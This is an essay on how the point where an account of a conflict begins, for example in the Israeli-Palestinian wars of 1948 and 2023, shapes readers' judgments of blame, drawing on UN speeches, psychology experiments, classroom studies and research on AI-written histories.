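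OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them. On objective questions, the factual parts of an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". The assistant can acknowledge why a user might hold a view but shouldn't change its own position just to agree. On subjective questions, it can state its interpretation and assumptions and give its reasons. Users and developers can explicitly override this rule. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how closely they follow it.

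The rule allows a model to move the beginning if the model separates the wording of a question from its contrast. "Why did A raid B in March?" and "Why did A launch its unprovoked raid on B in March?" have the same contrast, March rather than some other time. The answers should cover the same period and give the same facts, and the second user should also learn of any provocation. "Why did A raid B rather than its other neighbour?" has a different contrast, so the account may begin at a different point.

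Other questions are harder to sort. "What did A do to make B attack?" is a question about why B attacked rather than staying at peace, but its wording implies that the reason lies in something A did. The model should answer the underlying question by considering both A's acts and B's own ambitions, and it should say so if the ambitions mattered more.

Keeping the facts consistent is also not enough, because the answers about the buses and the lost homes could agree on every date and still leave out what the other side would mention. This view therefore needs the truthfulness standard's test for omissions, which is whether learning the missing fact would change the user's view of the events. By that test, someone who asks about the buses should hear about the killings ten days earlier. Someone who asks about the lost homes should hear that the departures took place during a war, and that the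 fighting had begun with Arab attacks on Jewish traffic. The user's question can determine where the account begins, but the model must still mention those facts.

### Whether choosing a question is political

A company might like this view because it appears to remove politics from the answer. The user picks a question, and the model reports the relevant evidence. Kurki and Suganami (2012), in *Towards the politics of causal explanation*, give reasons to doubt that this removes the politics. They were replying to international relations scholars who distrust causal analysis partly because of its political consequences. Kurki and Suganami agree that causal analysis is political but don't think scholars should therefore abandon it. They think its politics are part of what makes it interesting and important, and that scholars should reflect on them more carefully.

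That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model should refuse to discuss the causes of wars because the subject is political. It is less helpful for deciding which causes to discuss first when a user hasn't said what they want to know.

Kronfeldner draws on two historians of cancer research for an example of how much this choice can matter. After the Second World War, governments worried about radiation and new chemicals and set limits on emissions. People who asked what caused cancer heard that industry did. During the 1980s, researchers found that individuals differ in how well their cells repair damage, while the hazards proved hard to remove from modern life. Attention moved to people's bodies and habits, and the advice was to eat fresh vegetables. Pollution and weak cell repair both contributed to cancer throughout, but which one was named affected whether governments pressured companies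 or patients. Kronfeldner also points out that those in the majority or in power usually decide which causes need attention.

Explaining a war involves a similar choice between immediate triggers and deep causes. Users who follow the news will ask what set off this week's violence. A model that answers correctly every week will name a long series of triggers but hardly ever mention an occupation or a militia's lasting refusal to accept its neighbour's existence. A model that always gave deep causes instead would fail to explain why violence broke out that week.

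One safeguard is to ask the same kind of question about both sides. If a model attributes the bus ambush to thirty years of Arab grievances and the massacre at Deir Yassin to the previous week's fighting, the user learns why Arabs came to fight at all, but only why Jewish fighters attacked when they did. A critic could notice this mismatch without deciding who was right.

Even a model that passed this check could favour one side. In the invented war, A is responsible for the occupation and B for the killing. If users only asked "why now?", the model could treat every question the same way and still name B each time. In a conflict like that, the model should also answer "why here?" without being asked.

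## How an earlier beginning changes judgments of a later act

Citing deeper causes of an attack can anger people even when the speaker condemns it. On 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, and from allied groups crossed into southern Israel. By Israel's later count, they killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians. They also took more than 220 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day.

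On 24 October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that he had condemned the attacks unequivocally and that nothing could justify deliberately killing civilians (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council*). He added that the attacks "did not happen in a vacuum" and described 56 years of Israeli occupation, the spread of settlements and the Palestinians' fading hopes of a political solution. He said those grievances "cannot justify the appalling attacks by Hamas" and that the attacks could not justify collectively punishing the Palestinians.

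Israel's ambassador to the UN, Gilad Erdan, accused Guterres of "expressing an understanding" for terrorism and called on him to resign, according to DW's *Israel calls for UN chief to resign over Gaza comments* (2023). Foreign Minister Eli Cohen cancelled a meeting with him and wrote that after 7 October there was "no room for a balanced approach". UN News (2023) reported that Erdan later said Israel would withhold visas from UN officials. The next day, in *Secretary-General's remarks at press encounter on the situation in the Middle East*, Guterres (2023) said it was false that he had justified terror and that he had done "the opposite".

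The American Jewish Committee (2023) objected more carefully. It acknowledged that Guterres had condemned the attacks and had said that grievances could not justify them. But it thought that his "long and out-of-context recitation" of those grievances suggested otherwise.

### Which history to add

Cohen also went back before October 2023. In the UN Security Council's record of the meeting, *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2023), he read from a poem that a Holocaust survivor wrote in 1942 and recalled the 1947 UN vote for a Jewish state. His history starts earlier than Guterres's, which goes back to 1967, when Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza. The Palestinian foreign minister, Riad Al-Malki, spoke of decades of occupation and a 16-year blockade of Gaza, but did not mention Hamas or 7 October.

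All three men went far back in history, but they disagreed about which events to include. The attack looks like the latest of many massacres of Jews if the account starts with the poem, and like a terrible response to dispossession if it starts with 56 years of occupation. Guterres's three sentences left out Israel's withdrawal of its settlers and soldiers from Gaza in 2005 and Hamas's seizure of the territory in 2007. Tor Wennesland, the UN's envoy for the peace process, spoke next and made much the same point as Guterres, but he mentioned "militant rule" in Gaza as well as the closure of its borders.

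### Slow harm and deliberate killing

People who want accounts to start earlier argue that a story beginning with an attack leaves out harm that can't be tied to a particular date. A blockade or a shortage of building permits hurts people a little every day, and no single day of it makes the news. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung called such harm "structural violence" in 1969, because people suffer it through institutions, without any particular person attacking them.

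They add that such stories favour the stronger side. A state that controls a territory can take land with a planning order and a bulldozer. The people who live there don't have those powers, and some of them turn to guns or rockets. An account that always starts with the first lethal violence will therefore often start with something the weaker side did. In the research on calm spells in Gaza, for example, a continuous blockade could not count as the start of an episode.

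This argument doesn't always favour the same people. Israel is far stronger than the Palestinians, but in a history that starts in 1942, the Jews face an overwhelmingly stronger power. Many Israelis also see their opponent as a group of hostile states, not just the Palestinians. Who counts as the weaker side can depend on the period an account covers and the parties it includes.

The opposing view is that adding history dilutes responsibility for a deliberate atrocity. Millions of Palestinians lived under occupation or blockade and did not kill anyone. Hamas's leaders chose to attack, and its fighters went from house to house. An account that moves from occupation to despair to massacre can make the massacre sound like something that happened to the people who carried it out. Listeners also assume that a speaker mentions a fact because it is relevant, so one who recites grievances two weeks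 after a massacre may seem to be offering them as a defence, whatever he says next.

Anyone who accepts that 56 years of occupation cannot reduce Hamas's responsibility for its attack must also accept that the attack cannot reduce Israel's responsibility for how it responded. By 24 October, the bombing of Gaza had killed more than 5,000 people, according to the territory's health ministry. Al-Malki made a similar argument when he told the council that Israel had killed thousands of Palestinians over the years and that nobody had suggested this entitled Palestinians to kill Israeli civilians. A defender of Israel could reply that killing civilians deliberately is worse than killing them in strikes on military targets. That reply depends on what each side did and intended, so it is equally strong wherever the account begins.

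The two positions are more compatible than they seem. One is about what an account leaves out, and the other about what listeners conclude from what it includes. They conflict only if explaining an act makes people blame it less than they should.

### Explaining, excusing and justifying

The writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, held that one must not understand what happened there, "because to understand is almost to justify". The historian Christopher Browning, who studied a German police battalion that shot Jews in occupied Poland, answered this kind of worry by saying that "explaining is not excusing". Pleasants (2021), in *Excuse and justification*, quotes both men and considers both positions too simple.

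By his definitions, to excuse an act is to accept that it was wrong but point to something that made it hard for the person to refrain or to know that it was wrong. To justify an act is to deny that it was wrong. Policemen who shoot civilians because they would otherwise be shot themselves might have an excuse. A woman who stabs a man to stop him attacking her needs no excuse, because self-defence is permissible.

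The table applies these distinctions to the bus ambush of 1947. The threat in the middle row is invented.

| Type of claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The gunmen wanted revenge for the Shubaki killings. | Evidence of their motives |
| Excuse | The ambush was wrong, but someone had threatened to kill the gunmen if they refused. | Evidence that they could hardly have refused |
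| Justification | It was permissible to shoot at the passengers. | A moral argument |

Pleasants argues that an explanation does not automatically excuse anyone, but he thinks explaining and excusing may still be connected. The connection may be "normative", meaning that an explanation gives people a good reason to blame someone less, for example by revealing that the person was threatened. It may also be "causal", meaning that an explanation leads people to blame someone less when they have no good reason to. Browning's denial that explaining is excusing doesn't rule out either connection.

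Pleasants also observes that people who worry about letting perpetrators off usually mean "excuse", even when they say "justify". This may be why Guterres's defence failed to satisfy his critics. He twice denied that the attacks could be justified, but he never said whether grievances made the attackers less blameworthy. On Pleasants's definition, the grievances offer little excuse. The occupation may help explain why Hamas found recruits, but it did not make it hard for some 1,500 fighters in a complex, organised assault to refrain from killing families.

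A model asked why Hamas attacked could address both worries by saying, "The occupation and blockade help explain Hamas's support, but they did not force anyone to kill civilians." It should describe Israel's response the same way: "The attack explains why Israel went to war, but Israel still chose how to fight it."

### How much a provocation reduces blame

Experiments can test whether explanations soften blame. Merrick Osborne and four colleagues ran five experiments, with 848 participants in the United States, to compare judgments of people who start being rude with judgments of people who are rude in return. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes the experiments in *Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility*.

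In one experiment, 135 Reddit users read an invented exchange in a forum they cared about. A rude reply followed either an ordinary post or an equally rude one. Participants were about seven times more likely to upvote the reply when it followed a rude post.

In another study, 240 people read emails between employees of a fictional company. They judged a rude reply less harshly if it followed a rude comment, but still rated the person who wrote it below the midpoint of the scale for morality and respect. They preferred a polite reply, and generally a neutral one, to a rude one. People can therefore learn of a provocation and still condemn the response, though they probably condemn it less, which gives some support to both Guterres and his critics.

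The effect also depended on whom the person retaliated against. In one experiment, 185 workers judged a coworker who responded to rudeness by being rude to an uninvolved colleague about as harshly as one who had started it. But in experiments with 288 hockey and baseball fans, the fans were lenient towards a player who retaliated against an opponent who had not committed the original offence.

The fans seem to have seen any opposing player as an acceptable target, while the workers did not see a colleague that way. If this difference extends to war, learning about earlier harm will soften a reader's judgment of an attack on civilians mainly when the reader already sees those civilians as part of the side that did the harm. But nobody in these experiments judged a killing, and people may be much less forgiving when the response is a massacre.

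### When the explainer seems to condone

Arthur Miller, Anne Gordon and Amy Buddie examined Levi's fear more directly in three exploratory studies, reported in *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (1999). People who first wrote an explanation of a harmful act were more condoning of the person who did it than people who formed an impression without explaining the act.

They also found that people draw conclusions about whoever gives the explanation. Participants who read a researcher's explanation that stressed the social situation thought the researcher was more condoning than did those who read one that stressed the perpetrators' character.

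Similarly, when Guterres explained an attack partly by the conditions in which Palestinians lived, some listeners concluded that he was excusing it. A model that explains a conflict by its background conditions may seem to side with the attackers for the same reason, and clearly condemning the attack may not fully prevent this. But the studies were exploratory, so they are better evidence that the effect can occur than of how large it is.

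*Explaining away responsibility* (Monterosso, 2005) found that physiological causes, such as a chemical imbalance, tended to exonerate people more than experiences, such as having abusive parents. Historical grievances are more like experiences, so a history of occupation may excuse an attacker less in readers' eyes than an illness would. However, the research did not test judgments of political attacks.

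### How people involved in a conflict tell it

The participants in the studies so far judged quarrels they had no part in. In 1990 the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman asked people to write about one occasion when someone had angered them and another when they had angered someone else. The same people tended to cover a longer period and describe lasting harm when they wrote as victims, but to describe an isolated incident that was now over when they wrote as offenders.

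Because everyone wrote both kinds of account, differences in personality can't explain the result. But the two accounts described different incidents, and people may have remembered worse offences against themselves than ones they had committed. In a later experiment by Stillwell and Baumeister, participants all read the same story and retold it as either the victim or the offender. Both groups distorted it to about the same extent, in opposite directions.

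In a war, each side has usually been both victim and offender, so the pattern would lead each to give a long history of what it has suffered and a short account of what it has done. The speeches in the Security Council fit this fairly well. *Expressing Equivalence of Responsibility and Victimhood* (Kasper and Demoulin, 2025) describes a related bias. In quarrels where both parties have done wrong, each often mistakenly believes the other made the first hostile move. The paper also cites an experiment in which readers assigned blame differently when protesters "attacked" police officers than when they "clashed" with them. The Israeli and Palestinian teachers who wrote about 1948 chose between the same two words.

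Lee, Gelfand and Kashima (2014), in *The serial reproduction of conflict*, tested what happens when such stories pass from person to person. They put 196 students into 49 chains of four. The first student in each chain read about a dispute between two groups over a party, rubbish, parking and a football game, then wrote the story out again for the next student, who did the same. Other students had judged the two groups in the original story equally to blame. In 25 of the chains, the story described one group as the students' friends.

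The table gives average ratings for the first and last students in the chains. Ratings of exoneration and blame run from 1 to 9, and ratings of revenge from 1 to 5. In the chains without friends, "own group" means the group that took the friends' place in the story.

| Rating | Friends involved: first student | Friends involved: last student | No friends: first student | No friends: last student |
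|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoneration of own group | 5.32 | 6.68 | 5.35 | 5.08 |
| Blame for other group | 5.17 | 5.75 | 5.49 | 5.04 |
| Wish for revenge on other group | 1.77 | 2.16 | 2.32 | 1.89 |

Bias on these measures grew as the story passed along chains of students with friends in the dispute, but not in the other chains. The students with friends in the dispute did not start out more biased than the others. The result for exoneration is the most convincing. The wish for revenge also grew, but only to 2.16, which is lower than the 2.32 where the other chains started.

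Lee and colleagues did not measure where the retold stories began. But each student could leave out a detail that made the friends look bad, and later students could not recover it. Much writing about old wars also retells earlier retellings, and language models learn from it. A model might therefore pick up a shortened history from writers who did not know anything was missing.

*Collective Victimhood and Responsibility Attributions* (Zahreddine, Licata and colleagues, 2026) examined judgments of a real conflict, the Lebanese civil war of 1975 to 1990. Its 405 participants, Lebanese Christians and Muslims, all read the same balanced history of the war in eight short texts, which described events that each side's factions had initiated. More religious participants still tended to favour their own side when they assigned responsibility.

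Another study, with 338 participants, varied which events people read about. Highly religious participants favoured their own side after reading about harm it had suffered, and divided responsibility more evenly after reading about harm it had done. Zahreddine and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bilali, in which people judged their own group's violence more justifiable when reminded of the group's past suffering.

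A starting point can produce the same difference, because it determines whether readers first see their own side as victim or offender. But the Lebanese researchers varied the episodes rather than the starting point. They also averaged responsibility for starting the war with responsibility for atrocities, so their results can't show whether people changed their minds about who started it.

### Dividing one side into several

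An account that goes back further usually includes more parties. A history of the 1948 war that begins in May of that year covers Israel and five Arab states, while one that begins in 1917 may add Britain, rival Palestinian leaders, and the Haganah, Irgun and Lehi on the Jewish side. Dividing a side into its parts can itself change how much blame that side receives.

In *Where the Blame Lies*, Halevy, Maoz and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 3,335 adults on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, racial tension in the United States and the gender pay gap. In each case, listing a group's subgroups separately increased the blame the group received as a whole.

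In one experiment reported in Harrison (2021), *Small Changes to Survey Questions Can Shift Who Gets Blamed*, nearly 190 Israelis divided up the blame for the conflict's persistence. When the options were Palestinians and right-wing, centrist and left-wing Israelis, participants assigned slightly more than half the blame to the three Israeli groups. When the researchers split the Palestinians into groups instead, participants assigned nearly 85 percent of the blame to the Palestinian groups.

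The form of the question probably explains some of this. Someone who divided the blame equally among the four options would give Israelis 75 percent without having any view on the conflict. Participants may also have used the extra options to blame Israelis from a political camp other than their own. Readers of an ordinary answer don't have to divide blame among listed options, so naming subgroups in a paragraph could have a much smaller effect.

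The experiments are still a reason for a model to name both sides at the same level of detail. For example, "The Haganah, the Irgun and Lehi fought the Arabs" divides only one side into its organisations. The same care might apply to events, since an answer could list one side's attacks individually and reduce the other's to "years of violence". This is a guess, because Halevy and colleagues divided groups, not periods.

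Starting the account of a conflict very early raises another problem, because the people who acted then may all be dead. In *When the Specter of the Past Haunts Current Groups*, Vallabha, Doriscar and Brandt (2024) studied when people blame a present-day group for what its predecessors did. They ran two surveys about real events, with 518 and 495 participants, and two experiments about invented ones, with 598 and 605. Participants blamed the present group more if it seemed closely connected to the past one, if it still benefited from the wrong, if the victims' group was still suffering, or if it had not met its obligations to make amends.

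An early starting point will therefore affect judgments of people alive today mainly when the account links the old events to the present. "Britain supported a Jewish national home in 1917" gives readers little reason to blame modern Britons. "Palestinians displaced in 1948 and their descendants are still refugees" describes continuing harm and may well increase the blame that readers give modern Israelis. Both sentences are true, so a model has to decide whether linking the past to the present helps answer the question.

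### When a model tells the story

If human storytellers can shift blame, a model presumably can too. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. In it, 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of ethnic studies. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote either in its default manner or with a liberal or conservative slant requested by the researchers. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

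Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 |

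The differences are calculated from unrounded averages. The default summaries had a small effect, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and Shu and colleagues did not find it when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Summaries with a liberal slant had a clearer effect, which appeared in all three groups. Summaries with a conservative slant mainly influenced people who were already conservative.

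This is good evidence that accurate histories can change opinions, but not that their starting points caused the change. The summaries could differ in wording, emphasis and choice of facts all at once. Participants also gave opinions about strikes and school curricula, not judgments of blame.

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which reports both experiments, also found that people who read AI summaries of historical events did better on tests of factual knowledge than people who read expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. That is an advantage if the summary is fair. But readers who remember a late-starting account well may be more confident in it, even though it doesn't tell them what happened earlier.

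Conversation can have larger effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with versions of GPT-3.5. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed some versions to be liberal or conservative. Participants discussed obscure political topics and divided a city's spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

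After talking with the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the money by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. After talking with the liberal version, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The bias swayed participants who noticed it about as much as those who did not, though it had slightly less effect on people who said they knew more about AI.

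Labels that only tell users which way a model leans may therefore not help much. The experiment did not test notes that name an earlier event.

Fisher and colleagues gave the models strong instructions to be biased, so the shifts are probably larger than an accidental habit of starting in May 1948 would cause. But about four in five participants began discussing political topics by asking what the topic was. People who ask a model how a war began are likely to treat it the same way, as a reference work, and may not question where its account starts.

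### The experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments changes only the date at which an account of a real conflict begins. The Reddit experiment comes close, since it shows the same rude reply with and without a provocation. But participants who saw no provocation saw an ordinary post instead, so they knew nothing had provoked the reply. Someone who reads an account that starts late doesn't know what came before and may suspect a provocation.

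Starting earlier adds an event and also puts it first. Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023), in *Law and Order*, point out that in courts and in public argument people typically hear mitigating information only after they have heard about the offence. Guterres followed that order when he condemned the attacks before mentioning the occupation. In a history told in chronological order, readers will already have the grievance in mind when they reach the attack.

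An experiment could separate the two with three accounts of the bus ambush of 1947:

| Version | What readers see |
|---|---|
| Late start | The ambush, with no mention of the Shubaki killings |
| Early start | The Shubaki killings, then the ambush |
| Late start with explanation | The ambush, then the Shubaki killings as a possible motive |

The late-start version that omits the killings would need an extra neutral sentence, such as one about the buses' route, so that all three versions were equally long. Comparing the two late-start versions would show the effect of adding the killings, and comparing the two versions that include the killings would show the effect of putting them first. The researchers should recruit Israelis, Palestinians and people with no stake in the conflict, and ask separately how wrong the ambush was, how much blame the gunmen deserve and who started the war.

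Existing research suggests that readers who knew Lehi had killed the Shubakis would blame the gunmen somewhat less, but would still condemn the ambush. The reduction in blame could be very small among readers who see the bus passengers as uninvolved in those killings.

The effect of order is harder to predict, and it matters more for how a model should answer. If order makes little difference, a model could begin almost anywhere as long as it included every event that would change the reader's view. But if the difference is large, an answer that included all those events could still bias the reader's judgment of who is to blame, so a model would need a reason for where it begins as well as for which facts it includes.

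## What reading both accounts does to students

Classroom studies have come closer than laboratory studies to testing the effect of a balanced answer, because some pupils read two accounts of the 1948 war while others read one. In the fullest study, Tsafrir Goldberg, an education researcher at the University of Haifa, randomly assigned 176 Jewish and Arab pupils from Israeli high schools to one of three lessons on the war and the Palestinian refugees.

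Goldberg had a personal reason to run the study. He explains in *Cutting Across Time* that he had co-written a textbook that set a Palestinian historian's view beside Israeli ones. Right-wing educators feared that pupils would mistake propaganda for truth, and the education minister pressed the publisher to shred the book and issue a new version guided by the ministry. Goldberg made the educators' fear his research question. One of his three lessons drew on the disputed textbook, so he had a stake in the result.

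### One lesson taught in three ways

Each lesson lasted a school period, with about 25 minutes of instruction and 20 minutes of reading and writing. The texts were the same length, gave much the same basic information and were in the pupils' own language. Goldberg and Schwarz (2016) describe the teaching in *Harnessing emotions to deliberative argumentation in classroom discussions on historical issues*.

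| Lesson | What pupils read | What the teacher wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Single account | An authorised textbook chapter stressing that Israel was in the right | Correct answers in a short quiz, and national pride |
| Dual narrative | Excerpts from PRIME's book | Listening to both accounts without judging them |
| Critical analysis | Conflicting Jewish and Palestinian sources, with clues to each author's bias | Weighing the sources like a neutral "Swedish" historian |

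The lessons therefore differed in more than the number of accounts. Pupils who read PRIME's excerpts also had a teacher coaching them in empathy, and no group simply read the two accounts. If the dual-narrative lesson changed pupils' views, the coaching may be the reason.

Pupils filled in a questionnaire two weeks before the lesson and another straight after it. The questions covered their attachment to their own people, whether they thought that group was better than others, their interest in the other side's perspective, and their views on the causes of the war and the refugee problem.

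National feeling did not change significantly after any of the lessons. Goldberg concludes in *Increasing Understanding or Undermining National Heritage* that meeting several perspectives does not undermine it. That conclusion is too strong to draw from one lesson. A small change is easy to miss in small groups, and a ministry worried about national loyalty would be concerned with the effect of years of teaching.

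### Interest in the other side

The table gives the pupils' average interest in the other side's perspective. Higher numbers mean more interest.

| Lesson | Jewish pupils, before | Jewish pupils, after | Arab pupils, before | Arab pupils, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single account | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Dual narrative | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.77 | 4.21 |
| Critical analysis | 3.53 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 4.05 |

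Only two of these changes were statistically significant, both among Arab pupils. Their interest fell after the single account and rose after the dual narrative, by roughly half a standard deviation each time. The Jewish pupils' interest, which was lower to begin with, hardly changed. The finding that dual narratives make people more curious about the other side is therefore based on 23 Arab pupils.

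The single account was an Israeli one, so it gave Jewish pupils their own side's story and Arab pupils only the other side's. Goldberg acknowledges this imbalance, which he says reflects Israeli schooling. The two groups may have responded differently because of whose account they read, rather than because only minorities respond to balance. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach Jewish pupils from a Palestinian account alone and see whether their interest fell too.

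### Responsibility for one's own side's acts

The results on responsibility are less consistent with the case for balance. The main article on the study, *Looking at their side of the conflict?* (2014), reports how pupils' views of their own side's responsibility changed after the two lessons that included both perspectives.

| Lesson | Jewish pupils' view of their own side's responsibility | Arab pupils' view of their own side's responsibility |
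|---|---|---|
| Dual narrative | Fell | Rose |
| Critical analysis | Rose | Fell |

If pupils who assigned less responsibility to one side assigned more to the other, the dual-narrative lesson led both groups to place more responsibility on the Arabs, and the critical lesson led both to place more on the Jews. Neither lesson brought the groups together by making each more self-critical, which is what many supporters of balance hope for.

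The instruction not to judge is the most likely reason that a lesson in empathy would make Jewish pupils feel their side was less responsible. A pupil can feel sorry for refugees without asking whether soldiers drove them out. Jonah Hassenfeld, who has taught the conflict at an American Jewish high school, makes a similar complaint about dual narratives in general in *The Future of Teaching Israel's Past*. He argues that readers are asked to empathise but "never to inquire", which makes evidence secondary.

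PRIME's text may also have helped. A Jewish pupil could take the Israeli account's admission of some deportations as a full and fair confession. If the excerpts included the relevant passage, the pupil could also find reasons in the Palestinian account to blame Britain or Arab leaders instead. The critical lesson made it harder to settle for either view, because pupils had to decide which sources to believe.

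For Arab pupils, the dual-narrative lesson may have made it safer to admit fault. *The useful past in negotiation* (Goldberg, 2017) reports that Arab schools in Israel usually end their history course before the 1948 war and are officially barred from commemorating the Nakba. A lesson that presented the Palestinian account in its own right perhaps left these pupils with less need to defend it. However, the Arab pupils who became more interested in the Jewish perspective were not especially likely to accept more responsibility, so a general softening of attitudes doesn't explain both changes.

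These explanations are guesses, since the lessons differed in several ways at once. It is also unclear which change was an improvement. A pupil who accepts less responsibility may be dodging the truth or correcting an exaggeration, and the questionnaire measured the size of the change but did not compare pupils' views with what historians have found. Holding a model to the standard of truthfulness would require that comparison.

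### What happened when the pupils met

About two weeks later, Arab pupils visited Jewish schools to talk with pupils who had taken the same kind of lesson. *Look, Each Side Says Something Different* (Goldberg and Ron, 2014) reports on 75 Jewish and 85 Arab pupils, including a control group that had taken no lesson. The pupils talked mostly in pairs, in Hebrew, for 10 to 30 minutes, and tried to agree on who was responsible for the refugee problem and how to solve it.

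Jewish pupils dominated the conversation less when the pair had taken the dual-narrative or the critical lesson. Pupils who had read the authorised textbook, which gives a single account, agreed on a solution less often than the others, including those who had taken no lesson.

Goldberg gives the figures for agreement on responsibility:

| Lesson | Discussions | Ended in agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
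| None | 17 | 4 | 23.5% |
| Single account | 13 | 5 | 38.5% |
| Dual narrative | 15 | 8 | 53.3% |
| Critical analysis | 16 | 12 | 75.0% |

Only the critical lesson differed significantly from no lesson. The dual-narrative figure is in the hoped-for direction, but with 15 discussions it could be due to chance. Goldberg's 2017 article also divides the discussions slightly differently, with 18 in the critical group and 14 in the group without a lesson. In samples this small, a few conversations can change the result.

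Pupils who had met both perspectives also agreed with each other more often as they talked. About 30 percent of their remarks expressed agreement, compared with about 21 percent of other pupils' remarks. But the statistical test treated 126 pupils as independent cases, and two people in a conversation affect each other, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

In the transcripts, Amani, an Arab pupil who had taken the critical lesson, told her partner Nira that soldiers had asked her grandparents to leave their village for two weeks and that they had never been able to return. Nira answered that most of the responsibility lay with the army. Amani said she had never seen a Jewish person say so, and then readily accepted that some Palestinians had fled. They reached a friendly agreement partly by keeping a claim that neither had checked. Their final list of causes also included the Arab League,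 for persuading people to leave, although Nira had said earlier that she didn't know how true that was.

Yakov and Miyada, who had taken the dual-narrative lesson, spent less time on the sources. They asked each other to imagine being a Jewish leader or a Palestinian refugee. Yakov first said that he would simply have run, but came to see why a villager might also want to stay. He thought that hearing more opinions would bring him closer to what really happened. That works only if the opinions include the facts he lacks, and both of PRIME's accounts leave out the Irgun's bombs at the Haifa refinery.

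By contrast, Abed, an Arab pupil, had read the authorised textbook and could accurately repeat the majority's account of why Palestinians left. But he called it what "your textbooks" teach and had no interest in discussing it. He and his Jewish partner talked for over fifty turns and never agreed.

In a further analysis of these meetings, *The responsibility is on us*, Goldberg and Kupermintz (2017) examined discussions among 107 pupils. When Jewish pupils openly acknowledged their side's responsibility, their Arab partners tended to cooperate more, but the reverse did not hold. Gestures of empathy made no significant difference on either side. This is a correlation, and a cooperative partner may have made it easier for Jewish pupils to acknowledge responsibility. Still, the finding raises a concern about the dual-narrative lesson, which encouraged empathy but left Jewish pupils feeling that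 their side was less responsible.

The pupils had volunteered for "interesting research" about the conflict, and the researchers gave $20 towards a class party for each pupil who finished. The Jewish pupils came from secular city schools, so the results may not apply to pupils from religious families or to those who would have refused to take part. Goldberg concedes that some pairs may have reached agreement because they didn't want a rare meeting to end badly, but points out that this would affect every group. It is also unclear how long the effects lasted, because the pupils answered the questionnaire straight after the lesson and reread their texts before the discussions two weeks later.

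### PRIME's own classes

The Haifa pupils read excerpts from PRIME's book for part of one lesson. PRIME's teachers began using the first booklet with their own classes in 2003, and by 2006 the project had reached 14 schools, according to an article by NAFSA (2006), an American association for international education.

These teachers were not a typical sample. *The Other Side of the Story* (2009) explains that the project's leaders chose them through personal acquaintance and colleagues' recommendations, as people able and willing to work with the other side. They had 7 to 35 years of experience. They also needed extensive training, because each had to defend two narratives in class, including one that most pupils found alien. A less committed teacher might present the other side's account in a tone that encouraged pupils to ignore it.

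The pupils' reactions were mixed. Bar-On and Adwan reported that some were angry and could not see why they had to learn the enemy's propaganda. Palestinian pupils living under occupation found it especially hard to accept the other account. Bar-On told NAFSA that many children reacted "to the reality, and not to the information", but that quite a few were willing to listen and some wanted to meet children from the other side. Some parents on both sides did not want their children to learn the other side's version.

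These reactions are hard to interpret because the classes were taught during the uprising. A class that rejected the Israeli account in a week of curfews might have been more patient in a quieter year, and the pupils who did listen may have been exceptional. The reports also lack a comparison class, so they can't show whether the same pupils would have become more or less open with an ordinary textbook.

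PRIME knew this and planned a better test for 2007, which Adwan and Bar-On described in print. Eight Israeli and eight Palestinian teachers would each teach one class with the booklet and another with standard texts. Observers would follow both classes for eight weeks and question pupils before and after. Using the same teacher for both classes would have kept an unusually good teacher from making the booklet look effective. The evaluators also intended to measure learning as well as attitudes. The reactions that Bar-On described in 2006 came from the earlier trials, which had no such comparison and did not measure learning.

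### Northern Ireland and other programmes

A few months of lessons may matter less than years of growing up in a divided society. Northern Ireland's school curriculum presents several interpretations of the past. In *Trying to "See Things Differently"* (2012), Keith Barton and Alan McCully found that pupils came to identify more strongly with their own community's view of history over time. Many picked out the parts of the curriculum that supported that view and used them to argue for it.

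There is a real risk that a user who receives the strongest case for each side will come away with better arguments for the opinion they already held, much as PRIME's evaluator found with the pilot classes. But teenagers often become more politically committed as they get older, and Barton and McCully's finding does not show what would have happened to the same pupils under a one-sided curriculum, which might have made them more partisan still.

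Barton and McCully suspect that detached analysis doesn't change deeply held stories and that pupils need to engage with them emotionally. In the Haifa study, however, Jewish pupils took more responsibility after the analytical lesson than after the empathetic one. Both could be right, since an opinion given straight after a lesson may not last once pupils are back home with their families.

*Facing History and Ourselves*, an American programme, has better outcome data than PRIME. It teaches the history of mass violence alongside lessons on prejudice and democracy, and asks pupils to consider conflicting points of view. Evaluations have found improvements in moral development, attitudes to other groups and critical thinking. Because the programme uses many methods together, nobody can say how much the conflicting viewpoints contributed. Its pupils often study events in which their own communities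 had no part, which may make it easier to keep an open mind.

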